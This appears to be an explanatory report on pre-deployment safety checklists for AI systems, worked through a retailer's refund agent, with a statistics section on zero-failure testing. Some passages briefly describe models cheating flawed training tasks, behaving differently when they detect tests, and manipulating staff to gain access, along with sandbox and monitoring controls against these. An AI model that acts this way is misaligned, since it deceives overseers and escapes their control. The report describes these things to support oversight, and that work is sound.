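# Pre-deployment safety checklists and self-assessment for AI systems

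## What a pre-deployment checklist is

A pre-deployment checklist is a fixed list of checks that an organisation completes before it puts an AI system to use. The checks usually cover how the system behaves in tests, which data and tools it can access, who monitors it once it is running, and how to switch it off. Companies that train large AI models use these checklists before a release, and so do organisations that buy access to those models to build their own services, such as a bank that wants an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) to process loan applications.

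The organisation that wants to release an AI system usually also checks it. Its verdict is a self-assessment, meaning a judgement of a system's safety by the organisation that builds or deploys it. The obvious weakness is that this organisation has an interest in releasing the system. Self-assessment is used anyway because the builder tends to know the most about the system. Large construction projects work in a similar way. Parrish's *Atul Gawande* reprints a passage about building inspectors from *The Checklist Manifesto*, a book by the surgeon Gawande. Inspectors do not recompute the wind forces on a skyscraper, because no single inspector knows enough to do so. They mostly make sure that the builders have proper checks in place, then have the builders sign affidavits that the structure meets the code.

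Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to handle its refund requests. At full scale, the agent will handle 50,000 requests a day, and the retailer has decided that it must not send one customer's personal data to another more than once in 10,000 requests. Even an agent that meets this limit could leak data five times a day.

Deployment means putting the system to use, and it happens in stages. In internal deployment, only the developer's own staff use the system. Limited deployment opens it to selected users, and general deployment opens it to the public or a whole organisation. The retailer might let the team that built the agent try it first, then give it 500 real requests a day, then all 50,000. A checklist can be used before each stage. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, a 2026 paper on AI tools for teams that defend computer networks, describes a finer sequence. The tool first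 goes through offline tests, replays of past incidents and simulated attacks. It then enters a "shadow-mode" pilot, where it runs on live work alongside staff who do not yet rely on it, and only then moves to limited production.

The release review is the meeting or procedure in which people examine the completed checklist and then approve, delay or refuse release.

### Evaluations, audits and safety cases

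A model evaluation is a measurement. The retailer's engineers send the agent several thousand made-up refund requests and count the replies that contain someone else's address. That count is evidence for one item on the checklist, but it doesn't show whether the engineers tested the version that will go live or whether anyone on the night shift can turn the agent off.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that an agent can fail because it behaves badly, but also because its instructions are weak, its compliance evidence is missing or nobody has adequate control of it. The paper proposes an index that combines separate scores for these. *READY or Not* (2026) likewise assesses the AI and its human supervisors together, including how much supervision the system needs and what it costs to run. Unlike a plain checklist, a combined score can let a high mark for behaviour make up for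 a missing off-switch, unless each part has a required minimum.

In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks the records and the practice against a standard. An auditor at the retailer would start from the finished checklist, ask for the test logs behind the personal-data item, and check that the version number in the logs matches the version now answering customers. People also use the word more loosely, as when Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* uses "audit" for inspections by the company's own launch engineers.

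A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The retailer might argue that leaks will stay below one in 10,000 because the lookup tool opens only the logged-in customer's record, and because tests under realistic conditions found no way around that restriction. A safety case must explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough, whereas a team can complete a checklist without writing that reasoning down. Teams use a separate method to build a safety case.

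### From the cockpit to the AI lab

Pilots used written reminders long before anyone required them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) traces a close ancestor of the modern list to a British squadron's notes on the Bristol Fighter in March 1918. A crash made the practice standard. On 30 October 1935, Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio with its elevator, the tail surface that tips the nose up or down, still locked. It reached about 300 feet, stalled, fell and burned. The pilot, Ployer Hill, an experienced tester on his first flight in the type, and Boeing's own test pilot both died of their injuries. In the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, a survivor recalled that neither he nor Hill had released the lock.

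The investigating board thought it unlikely that any pilot taking off in those conditions would have discovered the lock in time, which is a strong argument for checking beforehand. The Army Air Corps considered human memory the limiting factor, rather than the aircraft's size or complexity. Its staff wrote checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing, and after landing.

Surgery followed much later. The World Health Organization published its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The list has 19 items and three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the team leaves the operating room. One person, often a nurse, leads the discussion and should hold the team back until each step is settled, according to WHO's *Patient safety* (2014). (Whether the list saves lives is disputed, and the dispute has a lot to do with how hospitals use it.)

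Software companies had meanwhile developed similar checklists. Google's original *Launch Coordination Checklist* dates from about 2005 and covers matters such as expected traffic and what happens if a machine fails. Google was at times launching up to 70 products and features a week, and Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, credits a common checklist with making the results of launch reviews reproducible. The company later turned the checklist into an automated self-service tool. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues set out 28 tests and monitoring needs for machine learning. They did so because ordinary software testing assumes that engineers can state in advance what a program should do, which is often hard for a trained model.

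All of these lists were about reliability, but around 2018 people began to write checklists about ethics. Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil argued in O'Reilly's *Of Oaths and Checklists* that checklists, unlike oaths, "connect principle to practice", because people swear an oath once but work through a checklist every time. In O'Reilly's *Data's day of reckoning*, from the same year, a team cannot move to the next stage until it can answer yes to every question on the list. The makers of Deon, a data-ethics checklist that drew on the Loukides article, were less strict. They encouraged teams to strike out whatever did not apply, in a passage that appears in Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018).

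By 2020 there were enough of these checklists for researchers to study them as a group. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) found that few seemed to have had much input from the people who would use them. The researchers then designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies.

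The newest kind of checklist, the safety framework, concerns catastrophic harm. It is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. The first appeared in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. The rules are typically conditional. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, the company may not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, such as giving a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, so a check just before release would come too late. Nine of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting deployment.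 Those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not, which makes them weaker as checklists.

### Reminding people, and making them talk

Checklists do two different jobs. In aviation and medicine, a checklist is often a memory aid that keeps a tired or hurried person from leaving out a step everybody agrees on. In structural engineering, it is meant to make sure that the people concerned have met and discussed what could go wrong, much of which nobody could have written down beforehand. Madaio and colleagues think AI ethics has tended to borrow from the first kind when the second would be a better model.

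Builders of skyscrapers use both kinds of checklist. Communication Currents, drawing on Gawande, describes a room full of colour-coded lists for the electrical, plumbing and concrete work, and another list that required regular meetings between the experts in each field.

The two overlap more than this suggests. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) gave eight objectives for the cockpit list. Only one was to help the pilot's recall. Others included letting crew members check one another and giving managers and regulators some quality control over the pilots. WHO likewise wrote in its implementation manual that the surgical list should both reinforce accepted practices and improve communication. It probably makes more sense to classify individual items than whole lists.

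Many items on an AI release checklist are reminders, such as checking that engineers have tested the exact version that will go live, that logging is on, and that someone has tried the off-switch. Google's launch checklist consists largely of similar items. For example, if a product stores persistent data, the team must set up backups. Google wants evidence that every question is important, ideally from a previous launch disaster. This is a sensible way to keep the list short, but it also shows the limits of reminders, since a list based on past disasters doesn't cover new kinds. Google ran into this problem with Android. Its engineers could fix a bug in Gmail within hours or days, but they didn't have that control over software on other people's phones. The launch engineers therefore met with mobile specialists to work out which of the old questions still applied and what was missing.

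Discussion items suit the parts of a release where nobody has listed the dangers yet, such as who might be harmed, how people might misuse the system, and what a more capable model makes possible that its predecessor did not. Madaio and colleagues included an item for the team to consider whether the system should exist at all. A yes-or-no box is poorly suited to that question, and they criticise earlier AI ethics lists for making hard decisions look like "a deceptively simple compliance process". They also left out numerical thresholds, after participants warned that teams would game them.

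*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) seems to give the opposite advice, that organisations should turn business requirements into measurable criteria before testing. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the right approach depends on the risk. The retailer can count leaked addresses, so it should set a limit and hold the agent to it. But its support staff, lawyers and designers need to settle whether the agent should ever refuse a refund on its own authority before there is anything to count. Safety frameworks also mix reminders and discussion. Running the agreed tests is a reminder item, but deciding which routes to catastrophe the tests should cover takes discussion and is probably harder.

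### Developers and deployers

A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts a model to use, often one that someone else built. One company can do both, as when an AI lab sells its own chatbot. The law gives the two roles different duties, which this report covers when it discusses outside checks, but in practice they differ in what each can see.

The developer can examine the training data, test for dangerous capabilities before outsiders have access, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. But it cannot know much about the retailer's customer database or what the refund agent's lookup tool returns when two customers share a name.

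The retailer can find that out. Huo and colleagues wrote their checklist for organisations in its position, and it rests on the agent's "trajectory", the recorded sequence of its reasoning steps, tool calls and what came back from them. They argue that this record is available for any agent, including one that runs on a closed model whose weights the deployer never sees. Before deployment they want an organisation to:

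- set up a system that captures trajectories;
- work out, with people who know the field, how the agent is most likely to fail there;
- define acceptance criteria, meaning measurable conditions that the agent must meet;
- run complete workflows in a copy of the real environment, checking what the agent did to databases and outside services as well as what it replied;
- settle which decisions need human review, and how to roll the system back.

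The retailer could do all of these without the model developer's help. Perhaps few deployers go that far now. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests dealt with security, privacy, performance and similar requirements.

If the model is closed, the retailer cannot inspect how it was trained and has to rely on the developer's self-assessment or an outsider's assessment. It can record this dependence in its checklist. Google's launch checklist has a section for dependencies, with questions about which third-party code, data and services a launch relies on. The retailer might add a question about what it will do if the developer changes or withdraws the model.

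A deployer needs to adapt the developer's checklist to its own operations. In the aviation research that Madaio and colleagues review, aircraft manufacturers often designed the checklists and airlines seldom adapted them. Crews then skipped or combined items that seemed to duplicate other checks, and so missed critical actions.

### Completion and fidelity

Completion means that a check is recorded as done, and fidelity means that the right people did it as intended and with attention. Suppose the retailer's list has an item "rollback tested". An engineer who reads the rollback instructions, finds them plausible and ticks the box has completed the item without fidelity, which is box-ticking. An engineer who switches the agent off in the test environment and watches the requests pass to human staff has achieved both, but the tick on the list looks the same.

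People who work with checklists in other fields have repeatedly found that having a checklist isn't enough. WHO concluded from a disappointing Canadian study that simply telling people to use the surgical checklist won't work, and Lifebox's *Checking In On the Checklist* attributes the checklist's effect to how well hospitals implement and reinforce it. One of Madaio and colleagues' participants remembered software teams who thought that ticking off a security checklist made them good, but who "were not good."

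Fidelity is easier to verify for reminder items than for discussion items. A rollback trial leaves a timestamped log that a manager can check. A meeting about misuse leaves minutes, which show who attended and perhaps what they said. To judge whether the discussion was serious, the manager would have to look for a change that resulted from it, such as a permission the team took away from the agent. Even that is an imperfect sign, because a careful discussion sometimes leaves the design unchanged.

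## Writing the checklist

Some checklist items are so vague that a team could hardly fail them. Telluride Foundation's *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025) includes the question "Are we respecting the privacy of donors, beneficiaries, and stakeholders?" Nearly every organisation would answer yes, because the question sets no standard for respecting privacy and requires no evidence. Suppose the first draft of the retailer's list contains a similar item, "privacy risks have been addressed". The engineers could tick it after a month of testing or a five-minute chat, and nobody at the release review could tell which.

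To write a better checklist, the retailer has to state what the agent is for and what it is allowed to do, work out what could go wrong, and turn each hazard into an item the agent could fail.

### Use and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), offers a useful way to describe a system, although it deals with much larger harms than a leaked address. It covers events in which people can no longer contain an AI system, or can do so only at great cost. Stix and her co-authors found no agreement among researchers on which capabilities would make such an event possible, or on the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. They therefore concentrate on a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, which the people deploying it can settle today.

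A deployment context combines a use and an environment. An army might use one AI system to transliterate archive documents and another to help choose targets. Both systems are in the same environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an email account or the ability to run code. Permissions determine how it may use them. The refund agent's connection to the payment system is an affordance, and a £100 ceiling on refunds limits its permissions.

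The retailer's description might look like this:

- Use: answering refund requests by chat, for orders from the retailer's own website, at up to 50,000 requests a day.
- Environment: the live customer database, payment system and stock system, with support staff on duty day and night.
- Affordances: a lookup tool, a refund tool and a tool for replying to the customer. The agent has no web access and cannot run code.
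- Permissions: the agent may read the logged-in customer's record, refund up to £100 to the card that paid, and reply in the chat where the request arrived. Staff decide everything else.

Stix and colleagues advise deployers to remove any affordance that the task doesn't need and to keep permissions to the minimum. The refund agent can reply in the chat, so it doesn't need a general email tool, which would probably be handy but would let it write to anyone. Stix and colleagues also want deployers to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed staff into granting them more access. This is unlikely with a refund agent, but the retailer can easily guard against it by letting only one named manager change the agent's permissions. The same rule helps against a fraudster who talks a support worker into changing them.

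In some contexts, no set of restrictions is enough. The playbook gives direct control of nuclear weapons as an example of a use to reject, regardless of its benefits or safeguards.

### What could go wrong

The description suggests many of the hazards. Stix and colleagues recommend going through every action an affordance could enable and its bad consequences. With the refund tool, the agent could pay the same customer twice, or pay a customer who has simply typed that a manager approved the refund. Stix and colleagues also want deployers to look for failures that spread from one system to another. If the agent wrongly records a coat as returned, the stock system may add it to the inventory, and the website will then sell a coat that isn't in stock.

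Other hazards show up only when people study the agent at work. Huo and colleagues recommend that engineers and experts in the field review a sample of trajectories together and write down the recurring faults. They cite a study of 120 trajectories in which software-engineering agents reasoned incoherently, failed to use their tools' output, or kept repeating the same action. But they warn that the main failures may differ in other fields. The retailer's support staff might know, for example, that couriers type notes such as "left with Mr Okafor at number 12" into a customer's record, sometimes with the phone number of Mr Okafor, who may well be a customer too. An engineer reading the list of permissions would be unlikely to think of this.

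Suppose the retailer finds five privacy hazards. The lookup tool may open the wrong record. The agent may pass on somebody's details by another route, such as the courier's notes. Stored logs may expose customers' details, the model's developer may keep those details, and a fault may leak data for hours before anyone stops it.

### Five items in place of one

The retailer turns each hazard into a checklist item with an acceptance criterion, the evidence that will show whether the agent meets it, an expiry date for that evidence, and an owner. It also marks which items are blocking, meaning that failing any one of them stops the release regardless of the other results.

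| Item | Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Owner | Evidence expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool opens only the logged-in customer's record (blocking) | The tool refuses all of 2,000 attempts to open someone else's record, including attempts between customers who share a name or address | The tool's access log from the test environment | Head of customer data | After 90 days, or when the tool or database changes |
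| The agent rarely sends one customer's personal data to another (blocking) | No more than one leak in 10,000 requests | Full recordings of realistic test requests, with the versions of the model and its instructions | Lead engineer | After 90 days, or when the model, instructions or tools change |
| Stored logs contain no readable customer details | A search of the logs finds none of the details of 500 invented customers used in testing | The search results and the script that produced them | Security manager | After 180 days, or when the logging changes |
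| The model's developer does not keep customer data or train on it (blocking) | A signed contract forbids both and covers the exact service in use | The contract and the account settings | Company lawyer | When the contract or its terms change |
| Staff can stop a fault that is leaking data (blocking) | In each of six drills, two of them at night, staff switch the agent off within 15 minutes | Timed records of the drills | Head of support | After 90 days, or when the shift pattern changes |

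The leak limit needs the most careful wording, because the retailer has to define both a leak and a request before anyone counts them. Suppose a customer asks where a present for a friend went, and the agent repeats the address the customer typed in at the checkout. That probably isn't a leak, but mentioning the friend's own orders would be. If the engineers counted each of the 12 messages in a conversation as a request, instead of the whole conversation, the leak rate would look 12 times lower without any change in the agent.

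The limit is a rate because an agent can respond differently each time it receives the same request. Huo and colleagues therefore advise organisations to base criteria on many runs, or on properties of the trajectory, instead of a single output. Showing that the agent meets the limit takes well over 10,000 test requests. The lookup tool, however, is ordinary software with a fixed rule, so any wrong record is a bug and the retailer can require that there be none.

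The checklist needs both items. An agent that can't open other people's records can't leak them, but the lookup item would miss the courier's note about Mr Okafor, which is inside a record the agent is allowed to read. And the agent could meet the leak limit with a faulty lookup tool if none of the test requests happened to involve customers who share a name.

The item on logs resolves a conflict between protecting privacy and investigating failures. Huo and colleagues want organisations to keep trajectories for at least as long as the rollout lasts, because engineers need them to trace failures. Deleting the logs every night would be better for privacy but destroy that evidence. The retailer can instead keep the logs and mask the names and addresses in them.

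The 15 minutes in the last item is a choice about how much damage to accept. At full scale, the agent handles about 520 requests in that time, so a fault that leaked data in every reply would affect roughly 520 conversations.

An owner should be one named person who can get a fault fixed. If the retailer writes "engineering" in that column, each engineer can reasonably assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Stix and colleagues suggest reassessing a deployment at set intervals and whenever its risk profile changes, so most rows define expiry by both a period and an event. When the evidence expires, the item reopens, even if nobody has found anything wrong.

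### Three published checklists

A deployer can take some of its questions from Huo and colleagues, who have written ten, each with a note on how to act on it. Five correspond to the pre-deployment steps listed earlier, and the notes add detail. Engineers should be able to search the stored trajectories by task, date and outcome. End-to-end tests should record delays, error rates and how the agent recovers from problems. The organisation should also sort the agent's decisions into those a person reviews beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards and those the agent makes alone. The retailer might put refunds above £100 in the first group, a sample of smaller refunds in the second and questions about opening hours in the third.

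Three questions apply to early deployment. Does the organisation monitor trajectories, with automatic alerts for odd sequences of tool calls and regular samples for experts to read? Can users report failures, and can engineers match each report to the trajectory behind it? When a task fails, does the organisation try to rescue it before rolling back or handing it to a person? A rescue might mean asking the agent to reflect and try again, or rerunning it from the point where it went wrong. Rescuing a refund task needs care because rerunning it after the money has gone out could pay the customer twice.

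The remaining two questions concern long-term use. Does the organisation turn lessons from past trajectories into changes to the agent's instructions, memory or tools? Has it measured and reported how thoroughly it tested the agent? Learning from experience is sensible, but each change produces an agent that the engineers haven't fully tested, so some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. Huo and colleagues recognise this danger, and their list of open problems includes who should audit an agent that changes its own behaviour. The question about thoroughness seems to come too late, because reviewers need at least a rough answer before they approve a release. A rough answer is acceptable because the field has no agreed measure of when an agent has had enough testing. The checklist also has no owners or expiry dates, so a deployer would have to add them.

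The playbook has eight steps, two on context and three each on affordances and permissions, and they overlap little with these ten questions. Huo and colleagues mostly take the agent's tools as given and test how the agent uses them, whereas Stix and colleagues would first check whether it needs the tools at all. Their approach produces items like the retailer's restriction on the lookup tool, which protects customers even if the agent misbehaves in a way that no test revealed. But the agent needs some access, and only tests and monitoring can show how often it misuses that access.

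An agent could do well on both lists even if the organisation deploying it isn't able to run it. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) propose a checklist for the organisation itself, based on two projects in a large public school system. In one, software estimates children's body measurements from photographs to help staff decide whom to refer for a closer look. The team collected data and developed an early model within two months, but getting approvals and access for more schools took over six more months. In the other, software checks recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty. Before wider use, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, precautions against stigmatising labels, and a formal route for referring a child to someone qualified.

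These cases suggested five areas to assess: approvals and fit with daily work, access to suitable data, capacity for human oversight, funding beyond the pilot, and legal compliance. Oversight is probably the easiest for the retailer to get wrong. Its description of the agent leaves refunds above £100 to staff. If 4% of requests are that large, staff will receive 2,000 a day. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each can get through 160 in an eight-hour shift, so the retailer needs 13 reviewers every day. The written procedure could satisfy a checklist item that reads "a human reviews large refunds" even if the retailer has too few reviewers to follow it.

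The evidence for this framework is thin. Both cases come from one education system, and Legara and colleagues describe them as grounds for the framework. They don't claim that they have validated it or that its five areas are complete. A deployer can still use the questions without evidence that they predict failure.

### Yes-or-no answers and graded evidence

A yes-or-no answer is quick to give, but it doesn't show how good the evidence is. A team can answer yes to "Have you run an end-to-end test?" whether it ran 50 scripted requests or 50,000 realistic ones.

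Grades convey more, but they can also mislead. The US military has long rated new technology on a scale of Technology Readiness Levels, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want separate assessments of test evidence, governance, data, alignment with commanders' intentions, and the readiness of the people who will use the system. They also tie the assessment to operating conditions, so the data for a drone's vision system trained only on summer images would rate low for winter operations.

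The retailer would probably do best to record the measurement and then mark it pass or fail against a limit set beforehand. "One leak in 60,000 test requests: pass" is almost as quick to read as a tick, and it lets a reviewer see how far the result was below the limit. If next quarter's test finds three leaks, the reviewer can also see that the agent is getting worse.

### Summed scores and blocking items

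The *Checklist for AI Deployment* (2023), written for governments by the US aid agency USAID, shows how a total score can hide "no" answers. It has 30 questions in six groups of five. A team scores each question 1 for yes or 0 for no and adds up the points, which takes about 15 minutes. "Privacy is ensured" is worth one point, the same as inviting local AI suppliers into the planning early. The privacy question has two sub-questions, one about building privacy into systems by default and one about safeguards for sharing personal information. A yes to either earns the point, because a team needs a yes on only half of a question's sub-questions for full credit. Under this rule, a project could answer no to 11 of the checklist's 24 sub-questions and still score 30 out of 30.

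USAID intended the exercise for the start of the design phase, as a way of thinking about readiness. It suggests that a group reconsider if it scores less than 5, which takes only one lost point, and warns that even a project with a high total may need another look. But a project can go ahead with any score. If an organisation used the total as its pass mark, good procurement could make up for missing privacy safeguards.

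Giving important items more weight doesn't really solve this. Suppose the retailer awards one point for each of its five privacy items and releases the agent if it scores at least four. An agent that leaks data in one request out of 100 would pass if it met the other four items. Even if the retailer made the leak item worth ten points, the other items would still earn the four points needed to pass, so the retailer would have to raise the pass mark too. Failing one item is certain to stop release only if the pass mark is higher than the combined points of all the other items. That item is then effectively a blocking item, and it's clearer to call it one.

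At the other extreme, every item can block the project. Under a guide from the US General Services Administration (GSA), a project team must answer yes to every question in a phase, and be able to defend the answers, before it moves to the next. This suits a short list of items that all matter. If the list also contains trivial items, the team will sometimes have to either delay the project over one of them or stretch the truth, and stretching the truth will probably be more common.

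University of Rochester Medical Center's *DIRECT Digital Ethics Checklist* uses an asterisk to mark critical safeguards, such as whether patients know when they are dealing with an AI. A "No" to any of these should lead to an immediate pause and an ethics consultation. The centre also recommends pausing if any section has more than two answers of "No" or "Unclear". The "Unclear" option is valuable because someone who doesn't know whether the logs are masked would otherwise have to guess. Under the centre's instructions, only a "No" on a critical item leads to the immediate pause, but it would be safer to treat "Unclear" the same way.

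Some failures should limit a release without stopping it. Legara and colleagues divide shortcomings into "blocking" ones, "scoping" ones that restrict the system to a pilot, and those the organisation can monitor while it goes ahead. Unresolved doubts about whether data sharing is legal might stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators might only keep it small. Legara and colleagues decline to combine the five areas into a single score or to set cut-offs that apply everywhere. The retailer could use the scoping category for its drills. If staff switch the agent off in time by day but not at night, the agent could handle 500 requests a day during office hours while the head of support fixes the problem on the night shift. The checklist should state this option in advance, because otherwise a team that fails a blocking item may relabel it as a scoping item.

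Browne and Bailey go further and allow exceptions. Each of their five areas is a gate with a minimum standard, and they think a low result on alignment or test evidence should sometimes stop deployment. But they accept that an urgent need may justify fielding a system that only partly meets one criterion, as long as commanders know about the shortfall and take steps to reduce the risk. This may be reasonable in a war, but a retailer's busy season is a much weaker excuse, and the retailer would do well to name the items that nobody may waive.

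### Length and customisation

Huo and colleagues' ten questions, the playbook's eight steps and Legara and colleagues' 28 suggested indicators total 46 items, none of which mentions refunds. A team that worked through all of them would probably give most of them little thought. But a very short list may leave out the item that mattered.

One way to shorten a list safely is to keep only items whose failure would change the release decision. The retailer needs to know who will pay for maintenance next year, but a budget meeting can settle that. Routine engineering checks can stay in the engineers' own procedures, with one item on the release list that requires their results. Another useful test, from Legara and colleagues, is whether a deployment team can realistically assess and change a condition before release. They leave out conditions such as public trust in AI for this reason, though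 they consider them important.

A general list lets managers compare one release with another, but it will contain items that make no sense for some systems. In a study from Microsoft, Madaio and colleagues offered their fairness checklist as a starting point and expected teams to add, revise and remove items to suit their system. Customisation is useful because the same fairness item would require quite different tests for different systems. A speech recogniser may fail people with certain accents, while a refund agent may fail customers who share a name.

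A team that tailors its own checklist may remove an item it expects to fail. A company could guard against this by keeping a core that no team may change, such as the requirement that every system have an owner and a working off-switch, and letting each team write the rest. Someone outside the team should approve any deletion from the general list, with the reason in writing, before testing starts. Acceptance criteria also need local adjustment. Legara and colleagues think institutions can share structured questions but not a fixed scoring rule. "How often may the system disclose personal data?" is a good question for both a retailer and a hospital, but one in 10,000 could be tolerable for refund histories and terrible for HIV test results.

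### When a list is too weak

Even when a team passes every item, somebody still has to conclude that the system is safe enough. That step is small for the refund agent because the harm is limited, engineers can count it, and the retailer can begin with 500 requests a day.

The step is much bigger when nobody can test for the harm directly, as with a catastrophe, or when safety depends on several safeguards meant to cover for one another. It is also bigger when a new model may have capabilities that nobody considered when writing the list. In these cases a developer needs a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a particular deployment context, so an argument that covers a model answering questions doesn't automatically cover the same model with access to a payment system.

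Some developers now want this kind of reasoning well before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. A model that can use tools during training could do damage long before a release review.

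A report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. The documentation has to cover three parts of the technical work:

- Alignment training. Staff look for flawed training tasks that a model can win by cheating, and they track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- Containment. Several layers of security surround the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model runs. Testers keep attacking it, and the company stores the records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
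- Monitoring. Priority alerts have a deadline, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time.

Another team member then writes a dissent report, after looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The people training the model have to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, and this counts in their performance assessments. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might undermine the case, the company is to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

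Much of this would fit on a checklist. A team could make a deadline for answering alerts an acceptance criterion, and could tick off "dissent report written". But the dissenter needs an argument to attack, and a completed checklist only shows which checks the system passed. It doesn't show which assumptions would have to be wrong for the system to be dangerous anyway.

It's too early to tell how well this works. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The company was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice.

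The retailer doesn't need anything so elaborate, but it could attach a page of argument to its leak item. It might argue that the agent can obtain customer data only from the chat and the lookup tool, that the tool opens only the logged-in customer's record, and that the tool hides couriers' notes. A colleague looking for flaws would soon notice that this argument depends on each record belonging to just one customer, an assumption that none of the five items states. Support staff sometimes merge records by mistake, for example when two customers are both called Maria Garcia. The lookup tool would then pass all 2,000 of its tests and still show each Maria the other's address, so the retailer should find and separate any merged records in the database before the agent goes live.

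## What test results can and cannot show

Suppose the retailer's engineers send the refund agent 3,000 realistic test requests and find no leaks. The agent's true leak rate could still be above the retailer's limit. An agent that leaks once in 5,000 requests, which is twice the limit and means ten leaks a day at full scale, would pass this test about 55% of the time.

### A test with no failures

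If the agent's true leak rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance that it handles n requests without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a leak rate of 1 in 5,000 and 3,000 requests, this chance is 0.55.

The engineers don't know p, but they can work out how high it could be before a clean result became very unlikely. Statisticians often set "very unlikely" at 5%. The upper limit on p is then the solution of

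(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the leak rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 50 leaks a day at full scale. The retailer needs about 30,000 clean tests to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

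The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If an agent's true rate is above the limit, a test of 30,000 requests will wrongly clear it less than 5% of the time. That doesn't mean an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested agents are above it.

Allowing no leaks at all is hard on good agents. An agent that leaks once in 100,000 requests is ten times better than the retailer requires, yet it has a 26% chance of leaking at least once in 30,000 tests. The retailer can avoid rejecting it by running a longer test and accepting a few leaks:

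| Leaks found | Test requests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 78,000 |

A system that leaks once in 60,000 requests therefore passes. One that leaks three times fails, even though its observed rate is only 1 in 20,000, because its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 7,700.

The engineers should choose the number of requests before they start and keep the results of every run. If they repeat the 3,000-request test until it finds no leaks, the agent that leaks once in 5,000 requests has a 91% chance of passing within three attempts.

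### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that each test request is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the engineers write 30 requests and have a program produce 100 variations of each by changing the names and order numbers. If the agent treats all the variations of a request alike, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to only 30, and the upper limit is 3/30, or one leak in ten requests. The equivalent number is usually somewhere between 30 and 3,000. A rough correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variations of each request and r is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 3,000 tests to the equivalent of about 275.

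Sending the agent the same request many times measures how much its replies vary, but shows little about how the agent would handle a different customer.

Test requests also have to resemble real ones. Suppose one request in 500 involves a record with a courier's note about a neighbour, and the agent passes on the neighbour's details in one in ten of those cases, or once in 5,000 requests. If none of the invented test records contain such notes, the agent could pass a test of a million requests.

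Realistic conditions are hard to create, which may be one reason developers test some things so little. According to Huo and colleagues, few tests in open-source agent projects go beyond basic function. Most of those that do concern security, and far fewer cover speed, memory or recovery from faults. Security tests need hostile inputs, which are hard to construct systematically, and performance tests need realistic workloads. To test recovery, engineers have to cause faults deliberately, which current agent frameworks rarely support. For example, the retailer's lookup tool might time out under heavy load and return an old result belonging to the previous customer, a fault that would never appear in a test environment with little load.

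Engineers who test ordinary software can measure which lines and branches of the code their tests run. This measure is less informative for an agent, because its code may be short and most of what matters is in the tools it chooses, the order in which it uses them and what it remembers. Huo and colleagues found that practitioners rely on their own judgement about unusual cases, samples of trajectories and tolerable failure rates. Two teams that both report "thorough testing" may therefore have done very different amounts of it.

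Someone or something also has to notice each failure. Reading 30,000 recorded conversations at one minute each would take a person 500 hours, so the retailer will have software do most of it. A program can easily search for the invented customers' exact addresses, but that search will miss a reply such as "your neighbour with the red door has your parcel". If the program detects only half of all leaks, 30,000 apparently clean tests show a leak rate below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. The engineers can check the program by planting 200 leaks of different kinds in the recordings. If it finds 180 of them, the engineers need about 33,000 clean tests, instead of 30,000, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

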